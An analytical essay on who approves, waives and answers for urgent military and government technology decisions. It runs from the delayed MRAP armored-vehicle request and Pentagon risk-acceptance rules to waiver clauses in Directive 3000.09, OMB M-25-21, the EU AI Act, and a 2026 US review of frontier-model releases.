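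Hejlik's unit left Iraq soon after he signed, which probably made it easier to leave the request undecided. The council might well have turned it down. In April 2005 a Pentagon task force approved $92 million for 122 similar vehicles, and at the same price per vehicle Hejlik's 1,169 would have cost about $880 million, four times what Congress had just given the Marines for armored Humvees. The MRAPs already in Iraq also broke down often. But a refusal would have come with a date, reasons and the names of the people responsible. Because the default was to hold the request and there was no deadline, it was in effect refused without anyone being accountable.

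Hejlik later said that the armored Humvee had met the threat of 2005 and that he had expected an MRAP within two to five years. The Inspector General pointed out that his request clearly asked for something sooner.

In an internal study in January 2008, Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, blamed the delay for deaths. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study*, he also wrote that the acquisition staff had not told Hagee's successor why they shelved the request, which led the successor to give Congress inaccurate information. The Marine Corps then asked the Inspector General to investigate. After 68 interviews, the auditors found no criminal negligence and, like the 9/11 Commission, assigned no individual blame. Both of their recommendations concerned procedures.

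The most useful reform was already under way. POGO's *Government Audit* reports that in September 2007 the Navy's own auditors had concluded that the Marines' urgent-request process "was not effective". From July 2008, the Combat Development Command had to send every urgent request to the council for a decision. The council could still decide badly, but others could then ask it to explain its decision.

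### The joint route and the Gates decision

By the summer of 2005, the Pentagon had a second route for requests that could concern more than one service. The commander of all American forces in a region certifies a "joint urgent operational need". A directorate of the Joint Staff, the body that supports the country's senior military officer, checks whether it qualifies. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office under the Secretary of Defense, then finds a service or agency to supply the equipment. The most pressing requests are supposed to get a solution within 120 days. Requests concerning roadside bombs go to a specialized organization, whose director could approve spending of up to $25 million. Above that, the Deputy Secretary of Defense decided.

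The Inspector General concluded that the Combat Development Command should have asked Hejlik's headquarters to resubmit his request this way. Under the joint rules, the command had no way to forward it directly, and the auditors wanted that changed.

The marines in western Iraq in 2006 did use the joint route. They asked for 185 MRAPs in May and 1,000 more in July, as bombs under vehicles became more common. The first contracts followed in November, 21 months after Hejlik signed his request.

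Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, later credited a *USA Today* article with sparking his interest in MRAPs. He declared them the Pentagon's highest acquisition priority on May 2, 2007, and set up a task force to speed up production. By May 2008, 9,121 vehicles had been delivered, according to a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reproduced by DefenceTalk. By July 2009 manufacturers had produced 16,204, of which 13,848 were in the field.

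The program grew to more than ten times the size of Hejlik's request. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) put the task force's funding at $40.4 billion through the 2010 budget year. In September 2011 a separate GAO audit valued the acquired MRAPs at over $44 billion.

### What the speed cost

The Pentagon normally does most of its testing before placing large orders. For these vehicles, it tested and bought at the same time, and based each new round of orders on more demanding tests than the last. By July 2008, when testing was nearly complete, it had already ordered 14,173 vehicles. If the final tests had exposed a serious flaw, thousands of vehicles would have needed repair. The risk was reasonable because the basic design had been in use for decades and troops were dying in the vehicles they already had.

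MRAPs were tall and heavy, which made them prone to rolling over. Press accounts in 2008 reported dozens of rollovers. Some happened when the edge of a road gave way, and soldiers drowned when vehicles overturned into canals. Because the Pentagon had bought from several manufacturers at once, mechanics had to maintain many models with different parts. The heaviest models suited Iraq's paved roads better than Afghanistan's tracks, so in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter version for Afghanistan.

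The buyers may also have overpaid. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Systems Command awarded nine contracts in January 2007 without taking the proper steps to establish that the prices were fair, according to Military Periscope's *Audit Discovers Flaws In Marine MRAP Purchase* (2009). Gates's decision cannot explain that lapse, because it came months after the contracts were awarded.

The size of the benefit is in dispute. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan used Army casualty records to argue that MRAPs were little better at saving lives than armored Humvees, which cost far less. Pentagon officials rejected their conclusion. The comparison is hard to make fairly because commanders sent the safest vehicles down the most dangerous roads and the threat changed from month to month.

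### Who may accept a known danger

Somebody had to decide that soldiers would ride in a vehicle with a known tendency to roll over. The Pentagon has a safety standard for such decisions, and the current version, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. Engineers list the ways a piece of equipment could hurt people, then rate each hazard by the severity of its worst credible result and its probability over the life of the equipment. The two ratings together give a risk level.

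| Probability | Catastrophic (death) | Critical (severe injury) | Marginal (lost workdays) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Pentagon acquisition policy then assigns each level of risk to an official who may accept it. The program manager, who runs the purchase of that one vehicle, may accept low and medium risks. The program executive officer, who supervises a group of programs, may accept serious risks. Only the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a military service, may accept a high risk. The official must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users must formally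 agree first, according to the text of the standard on AcqNotes.

Suppose engineers estimate that one in 500 vehicles of a new type will have a fatal rollover during its service life. The standard classes the hazard as catastrophic because it can kill. On the standard's example scale, a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100 counts as occasional, so the risk is high and the service's acquisition executive has to sign to accept it. The manufacturer then widens the wheelbase and the Army improves driver training, which cuts the estimate to one in 2,000. The hazard is now remote and the risk is serious, so the program executive officer can accept it.

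With 10,000 such vehicles in service, the Army should still expect about five fatal rollovers, and the officer who signs can know this in advance. If accident reports later show a rate of one in 400, the risk is high again, and the decision to accept it goes back to the acquisition executive.

Under this system, larger risks need approval from more senior officials, and users have a say that patients lack in an emergency authorization. But the level of approval required depends on a risk estimate made inside the program. A manager who would rather not refer a problem to superiors has a reason to believe a lower estimate, and rushed testing makes it easier to believe.

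The program as a whole needs its own approval. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.02* (2015), the under secretary for acquisition approved major programs on the ordinary route, and could delegate the power to the services. (Autonomous weapons need a further senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive for urgent military need.)

The standard requires an official to accept the risks of equipment the military is about to use, but not the risks of going without it. In 2005 an official would have had to sign for the rollover risk of a new MRAP, but nobody had to sign for the risk of leaving marines in flat-bottomed Humvees. If the standard had also required a signature for that second risk, from more senior officials as casualties rose, Hejlik's request would have reached someone responsible for accepting it.

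### Thirty-one bodies and no one in charge

By 2011 the Pentagon had many more ways to handle such requests. GAO identified eight separate processes and at least 31 bodies with a significant role. According to its table, ten of those bodies could decide whether a request qualified as urgent, not counting the Marine Corps, where field commanders decided.

The Pentagon's urgent requests cost at least $76.9 billion over six budget years, more than half of it for MRAP armored vehicles. GAO had to compile that total from a questionnaire because the Pentagon could not readily provide it.

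Staff at one regional command complained that the Joint Staff did not explain why it turned down their requests. More than a third of the bodies did not supply the information needed to track equipment through the system, and some thought this was another office's job. The Army and the Marines each developed a mine roller, a device pushed ahead of a vehicle to set off bombs. Officials disagreed about which worked better, and nobody had run a comparative test. The organization that had fully or partly funded both rollers could not make either service adopt the other's.

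GAO had already reported in April 2010 that the rules did not clearly define who was responsible for what. In 2011 it recommended a single senior focal point with authority over the whole effort, common rules for every process, and a study of possible mergers. It also considered a gatekeeper in each service, but cautioned that this might improve accountability while adding a layer that slowed everything down, and that merging bodies that worked on the same problem might stifle competing ideas.

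The Pentagon agreed with all the recommendations. In August 2012 it issued a directive that made a committee of senior officials, the Warfighter Senior Integration Group, the focal point for urgent requests, with the power to set priorities, direct money and settle disputes. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the second-ranking military officer, chaired the group, though GAO notes that both later delegated the job to officials below them. Nobody had been responsible for monitoring until another new rule required the office behind a request to assess the equipment within 90 days of its first use.

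The Pentagon did not merge the 31 bodies. An internal review concluded that their overlap gave the department "legitimate depth", because several teams could try different solutions to a hard problem. The argument has some merit, since a second team may succeed if the first fails, but it is a weaker justification for having ten places that can reject a request.

### Was it the central decision that made it fast?

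The vehicle program stalled while many offices shared the decision and sped up once one man took charge of it. This timing suggests that sharing the decision caused the delay, but a good deal else changed in the same months.

Lack of money is the strongest rival explanation. The Marine Corps' 2005 budget could not have paid for 15,000 MRAPs, and Congress supplied the funds through emergency spending bills. Systems Command's early plan had two timetables, one with assured funding and one without. But lack of money does not explain why Hejlik's request failed, because nobody got to the stage of asking for funding.

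In June 2007 the Pentagon gave the program its highest industrial priority rating, DX, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of almost all others. That matters a great deal when armor steel or heavy tires are the bottleneck. According to the GAO summary, the rating also encouraged contractors to buy steel with their own money before they had orders. Only the secretary or his deputy can grant a DX rating, so it is better understood as a tool of central authority than as an alternative to it.

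Before Gates acted, the Senate had voted without dissent in March 2007 to add $1.5 billion for MRAPs, and a newspaper had brought the subject to his attention. After his decision, a member at a 2008 U.S. House hearing was still urging industry to go faster. Without this political and press attention, another secretary might have made the same decision later or approved only a few thousand vehicles.

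The smaller purchases allow a rough comparison. The Marines got their first bomb-clearing vehicles into Iraq ten months after requesting them, without a secretary's help. The joint request of May 2006 led to contracts in six months. Later evidence points the same way. Inside Defense reports that a subsequent GAO review found 26 of 30 urgent projects had met the Pentagon's expected delivery time or were on course to. For projects that could have gone faster, GAO proposed earlier funding and quicker contracting.

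A working process could therefore deliver dozens or hundreds of vehicles without a powerful leader. Gates's decision probably mattered most for scale, because only someone of his rank could put one vehicle ahead of every other program and commit $40 billion to it.

The Secretary of Defense already had most of the same powers in February 2005. A few months earlier, Congress had also let him waive purchasing rules for equipment that would prevent combat deaths, although the limit of $100 million a year would have covered only about 130 of the vehicles. The authority was in place throughout the 26 months between Hejlik's request and Gates's order, but nothing in the Marines' process required anyone to bring the request to the Secretary.

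## Waivers for governments' own use of AI

A written waiver clause can specify in advance who may set a rule aside, on what grounds and for how long, which the Marines' process left open. By 2026 governments had written several such clauses for their own use of AI in weapons, benefit offices and police cameras. The approver often works for the organization that wants the system, so it also matters whom the approver must tell and what happens after a refusal.

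### Six signatures for an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice.

Three officials must agree before a weapon enters formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the other two must agree again. The directive does not provide for a majority vote, so any one of the three officials at either stage can stop a weapon.

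Before development, the approvers check that the design lets commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. The approvers also check that the plans include realistic testing and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before the weapon is fielded, the approvers must verify that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and a monitoring system must be in place to catch changes that could make it fail.

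The approvers are supported by a working group of officials from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. This group is the closest thing to a recommender, although the directive does not require it to write a recommendation.

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that circles over a valley and attacks rocket trucks. If an operator picks out one truck on a screen and sends the drone after it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If the operator tells the drone to find any truck of that model, the weapon is autonomous, because under the directive choosing a type of vehicle does not count as selecting a target. The Army then needs three approvals to develop the drone and three more to field it. If it later wants the same drone to attack boats at sea, the new targets and surroundings probably differ enough that the Army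 has to go through the approvals again.

Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from senior review, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment instead of people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said the change made autonomous weapons much easier to use. He said a supply-carrying robot dog could have an autonomous cannon for its own defense without senior approval. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could attack them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

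Experiments also fall outside the review, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises. Whoever classifies a weapon therefore strongly influences whether the three approvers review it. The directive calls for a written record of any finding that a weapon is exempt, but a military service does not have to consult the working group.

### What the Deputy Secretary can waive

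The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Only the three under secretaries and the vice chairman, the same four people who would otherwise do the approving, may request a waiver. A general in the field would have to persuade one of them, and the directive sets no deadline for their answer, so a request like Hejlik's could lapse here too.

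The arrangement also lets officials bypass an approver who refuses to sign. If the policy chief refuses and the acquisition chief thinks troops need the weapon now, the acquisition chief can ask the deputy secretary to waive the whole review. This may be sensible in a war, but it means that no approver can block a weapon if a colleague finds the need urgent and the deputy secretary agrees.

The waiver covers only the senior review and the approvals that go with it. The military service still has to test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and design it so that commanders can exercise judgment. The directive's references to the Pentagon's safety standard also still apply, so the officials who may accept serious and high risks still have to sign for them. The waiver removes the senior check that this work has been done, which is a considerable loss when people are rushing.

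The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the deputy secretary to tell anyone outside the department. The annual defense law for the 2026 budget year partly fills these gaps by requiring the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, although the secretary may attach a classified annex. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

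An expected duration does not make the waiver expire, and the committees learn of the waiver only after it is granted. But they are a forum in Bovens's sense, because they can summon the deputy secretary and cut his budget, and they now have a specific waiver to question him about.

### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In March 2019, when the directive was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for any that did.

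Shortly before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, offered another explanation. Its *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the required signatures from the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries as a hurdle so high that no part of the department had tried to clear it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, suggested a more mundane reason, telling Breaking Defense that the old directive did not explain how to start a review or whom to approach.

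Whether the rule worked depends on which explanation is right. If it discouraged people from building badly controlled weapons, it worked without anyone using it. If program managers stayed away because they could not find the right office, it may have blocked useful weapons along with dangerous ones. Exemptions and long experiments would also produce a count of zero, and the 2019 statement does not show which of these happened.

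Later the Pentagon stopped giving the count. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. One senior expert said in August 2023 that the department had started the process under the updated directive but that the details were classified. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) still described the United States as not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory.

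According to the same primer, the Secretary of Defense must also report to Congress's defense committees each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The committees should therefore know how many weapons have passed the review. There seems to be little reason to keep that number from the public, which had it in 2019, since a total reveals nothing about any one weapon.

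### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, sets a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI systems reliable and controllable and holding commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties.

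CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The yearly cycle is new, but Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities in 2023, told reporters that year that the department has to reissue, update or cancel every directive after ten years. Yearly revision lets the directive keep up with the technology, but it also gives anyone who finds the senior review inconvenient a chance each year to argue for weakening that review.

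A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed rewrite would cut back testing or human judgment and lead to the deaths of American troops or foreign civilians. He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country's government might restrict American access to military bases there. An enemy who knew this, he wrote, could tamper with a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26.

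Outside experts disagreed about how much to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued in July that the definitions needed only an update. *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The choice affects who has to approve what. Under the 2023 definitions, software that finds and ranks targets is semi-autonomous at most if an operator then selects each one, however quickly, and the three approvers never review it.

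The 90 days ended on September 3. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version, and it is not publicly clear whether Hegseth met the deadline. Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 review and its waiver remain in force.

The June memorandum also contains a waiver clause for contracts. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on. The head of an agency may grant exceptions of up to one year where national security requires the relationship, but must report each one in writing to two White House assistants within 30 days and cannot delegate the reporting. The White House thus set stricter limits on keeping a disfavored supplier than the 2023 directive sets on fielding an autonomous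 weapon without senior review.

Some of this stemmed from a dispute with a supplier. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. With such safeguards in its contract, a supplier could refuse a use that every official had approved. The memorandum would take that power away, leaving the department's own approvers accountable for more.

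### One leader for each project, and a board to remove rules

Hegseth had signed a new AI strategy for the Pentagon on January 9, 2026. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms and AI agents for planning operations, each with a single accountable leader who has to show regular progress. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. Arms Control Today reported that Hegseth also ordered that day that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models.

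The project leaders are accountable for delivery, so everybody knows whom to hold responsible if a project misses its dates. The Marines had no such person in 2005. But a leader who has to answer only for lateness will lean towards release.

The strategy pairs these leaders with a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. These include many of the Pentagon's safety rules, such as those on testing and on connecting software to military networks. They also include Directive 3000.09, since no law requires its senior review. The directive reserves the waiver of that review for the deputy secretary, and the natural reading is that this clause prevails over the board's general power. If someone at the Pentagon took the other view, the board could set aside the review of a weapon without a request from any of the four officials.

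The duty to notify Congress also depends on which rule is waived, because it applies only to waivers under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. If the board waives a testing rule in some other instruction, no one has to notify the committees, even if that rule mattered more to the weapon's safety than the senior review did. Unless the board publishes its criteria and decisions, its waivers will be hard to distinguish from ad hoc risk-taking, even though a standing body grants them.

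Hegseth used a similar design for drones in the autumn. On September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and put Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, in charge of creating it, with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, as his deputy. Both report directly to Hegseth. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists their office's powers, which include recommending where money should go and trying out a new buying process. None of the listed powers amounts to approving an autonomous weapon. The services keep most of the funds and run most of the purchases.

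West is therefore accountable for speed, while the three approvers are accountable for whether the weapon is fit to use. That division is healthy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a November 30 memo in which West and Strasiser wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation they need. They were discussing authorities for purchasing and for running the command like a military service. If Hegseth also delegated the weapons review to West's office, that office would be approving its own work under a deadline.

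### A signature for saying no

The memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on September 28 comes closest to addressing what went wrong in 2005. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its main rules. Every approval hurdle gets a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

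If an approver misses the deadline, the weapon still cannot be used, and the request goes to someone with the authority to decide it. The late approver must explain the delay. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which the Pentagon's safety standard omits, alongside the risk of using the weapon.

Other provisions shorten the approval process. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something material has changed. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to give interim or time-limited approvals before the paperwork is complete.

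Many weapons that shoot down drones over a base would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they defend an installation against a sudden attack and target equipment. The memorandum also doesn't change the rules on when troops may use such weapons, according to the Pentagon announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reported on November 10, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had later issued a corrected copy.

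The weakness of the signing rule is that an official who refuses must write down his reasons and send them to a higher level, while the summaries mention no matching duty for an official who approves. This gives a cautious reviewer an extra reason to approve. The rule corrects the old habit of refusing by silence, but it could also lead a reviewer to approve a system with a hidden defect to avoid writing the explanation.

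### Civilian agencies

Outside national security, the main American rule is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. It was still the standard in June 2026, when the president told officials in a national security memorandum to keep their AI rules as consistent with it as appropriate.

M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which includes an independent review inside the agency and a formal acceptance of the risk. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the people who run it, ensure a human can intervene and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026,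 and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

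Suppose a disaster agency has a model that ranks storm-damaged houses by how urgently their owners need help, and a hurricane arrives before the agency has finished testing it. The Chief AI Officer could reasonably find that sending inspectors out in random order would leave more people in dangerous houses than using the half-tested ranking, and waive the remaining tests. She could also waive them when there is no hurricane, because the agency has a backlog and regards clearing it as critical. The memorandum does not require an emergency, so her decision depends largely on how strictly she interprets the word "unacceptable".

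The agency's chief AI officer must coordinate with other relevant officials, but she decides whether to grant a waiver and can revoke it at any time. Waivers have no fixed expiry date. She must keep a central record of them, reassess a waiver if the conditions of use change significantly, and report to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days of granting or revoking one. The agency must also publish a yearly summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, or state that it has none.

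On paper, this is the most open of the American clauses and the only one that requires publication, but well-documented examples of waivers are hard to find. Agencies may grant few of them. They also have easier ways to avoid the practices, such as deciding that a system is not high-impact or running it as a small pilot, which the memorandum largely exempts. When an earlier version of the rules came due in December 2024, agencies obtained extensions for most of the systems it covered, so they did not need waivers for those systems.

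Chief AI Officers are also an awkward choice to approve waivers, because the Trump administration has described them as advocates for AI within their agencies. An officer who has spent a year persuading a reluctant department to use a system then decides whether the department may skip testing it. OMB receives the report but does not have to approve the waiver beforehand, and the people whose benefits depend on the system have no say.

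M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the previous administration's rules for those systems immediately and allowed 90 days for writing new ones. During that period, at least, officials who wanted to use AI in intelligence systems had fewer rules to seek waivers from.

### Use before assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to both companies and governments, but exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls or decides who qualifies for benefits, must complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the check itself.

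Article 46 allows use before the assessment is complete. On a request that gives reasons, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, may authorize a particular system in its own country for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorization lasts for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay.

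The Article postpones proof of compliance, but the authority may grant the request only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. The official therefore has to be satisfied that the system complies before anybody has completed the procedure for finding out. If the system later fails, she cannot say that the law let her ignore the problem. She may respond by refusing most requests, or by accepting the provider's draft paperwork and hoping that it is right.

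The national authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the authorization as justified. Otherwise, the Commission consults the country and companies involved and decides whether the authorization is justified. If it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it. The system may already be in use during this review.

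In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without prior authorization, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request authorization during or after its use, without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard all the results.

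The effect of that penalty depends on the use. Suppose a fire service uses an unassessed system to rank emergency calls after an earthquake. If approval is refused two days later, the service can delete the rankings, but crews will already have acted on them. The penalty matters more to detectives, who may lose a lead they badly want to keep and so have good reason to ask for approval early.

Article 46 has little effect at present because no one needs permission to go ahead without an assessment that is not yet required. The EU has postponed most high-risk duties until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

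### Live face recognition and the 24-hour rule

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a short list of uses. One is live biometric identification by police in public places, for example with cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a watch list. The ban has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and human trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

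Even then, the police need permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority must find, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, location and targets are limited to what is strictly necessary. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they can register it later.

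In a justified emergency, police can switch the system on before getting permission, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational details.

If a child disappears from a station and the police turn on live recognition, they then have 24 hours to ask a judge for approval. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's answer. If the judge takes three days, the Act does not state clearly whether the cameras may keep running while the police wait. National law would have to settle that, and a careful legislature would set a deadline for the judge and require the police to switch the cameras off if the judge missed it.

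As with the hospital that uses a test before filing its request, whoever decides to begin is the real approver for the first day, and the Act does not specify that person's rank. It does specify what happens to the investigation if the decision was wrong. The consequences for the officer or the force are less certain, because each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities.

Still, this is the only one of these clauses under which someone outside the executive decides each case. A judge has no project to deliver or backlog to clear. He may well be deferential when a request comes in the evening and a child is missing, but by the time he rules he will often know whether the cameras helped, and he can refuse without having to face the minister who wanted the cameras used.

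### The clauses side by side

The American clauses have broader grounds than the European ones, and only the contract exception has a fixed maximum length. Under most of the American rules, an official whose request is refused must return to the ordinary procedure, because nobody was supposed to begin without permission. Under the European rules for urgent cases, some people may already have begun, so the rules must also cover what they learned before the refusal.

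| Clause | Permitted ground | Who recommends or requests | Who approves | Time limit | Who must hear of it | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | "Urgent military need", undefined | One of three under secretaries or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Deputy secretary of defense | None | Congressional defense committees, within 30 days | The senior review applies |
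| Contract exception in the June 2026 memorandum | The relationship is necessary for national security | Not specified | Head of the agency | One year | Two White House assistants, within 30 days | The agency ends the contract |
| M-25-21 waiver | The practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Other relevant officials, in coordination | The agency's Chief AI Officer | None, but a fresh look if conditions change | OMB within 30 days, and the public once a year | The agency follows the practice or stops using the system |
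| AI Act, Article 46, ordinary route | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environment or key assets | The applicant, with reasons | National market surveillance authority | A limited period, while the assessment continues | The Commission and other member states | No use until the assessment is complete |
| AI Act, Article 46, urgent route | Urgent public-security reasons or an imminent threat to life | Police or civil protection, during or after use | National market surveillance authority | As above | As above, without sensitive police data | Stop at once and discard the results |
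| AI Act, Article 5, urgent route | An urgent case within the listed exceptions | Police, within 24 hours of starting | A judge or independent administrative authority | As long as strictly necessary | Market surveillance and data protection authorities | Stop at once and delete the data and results |

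## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

Waiver clauses cover AI that governments use themselves. In 2026 the US government also began to influence when companies could release frontier models to everyone else, before publishing any rules on who decides. President Trump's June order disclaimed any licensing power, but by the end of that month the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI had held back a third model at the government's request.

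### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, and its third section covers the release of frontier models. The White House's text of the order assigns the design of the review to three departments: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Commerce's standards institute, NIST, already had agreements to test major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

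The review starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The Director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The drafting is loose, but he probably also decides whether individual models are covered. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. This is meant to let banks and power companies fix their weak points before attackers get a similar tool.

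The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. The 30 days also fall before the trusted partners get the model, not before its public release, and the order does not set how long the partners have it before the public does.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including any power to stop a model. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

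Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a dozen banks on September 1. It hands the model to the government on August 2, and the NSA finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. On August 31 the testers still think it is too dangerous to release. The order sets out no next step. The testers can warn the developer, but the developer can still go ahead the next day. In effect, the default is release, as one would expect from a voluntary scheme.

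| Role | Who holds it under section 3 |
|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | Not needed, because the order applies at all times |
| Recommending | The NSA and other agencies test the model, but the order does not ask them to advise for or against release |
| Approving | The developer |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Nobody |
| Monitoring | Mainly the developer, with a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
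| Revoking | The developer, unless an agency uses a power from another law |

Nobody is formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The developer accepts it in practice by releasing the model, but the order does not require a named person to record what the tests found and judge whether the risk is tolerable. The officials who ran the tests know the danger best but make no formal decision. The developer decides, perhaps without seeing all the results, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

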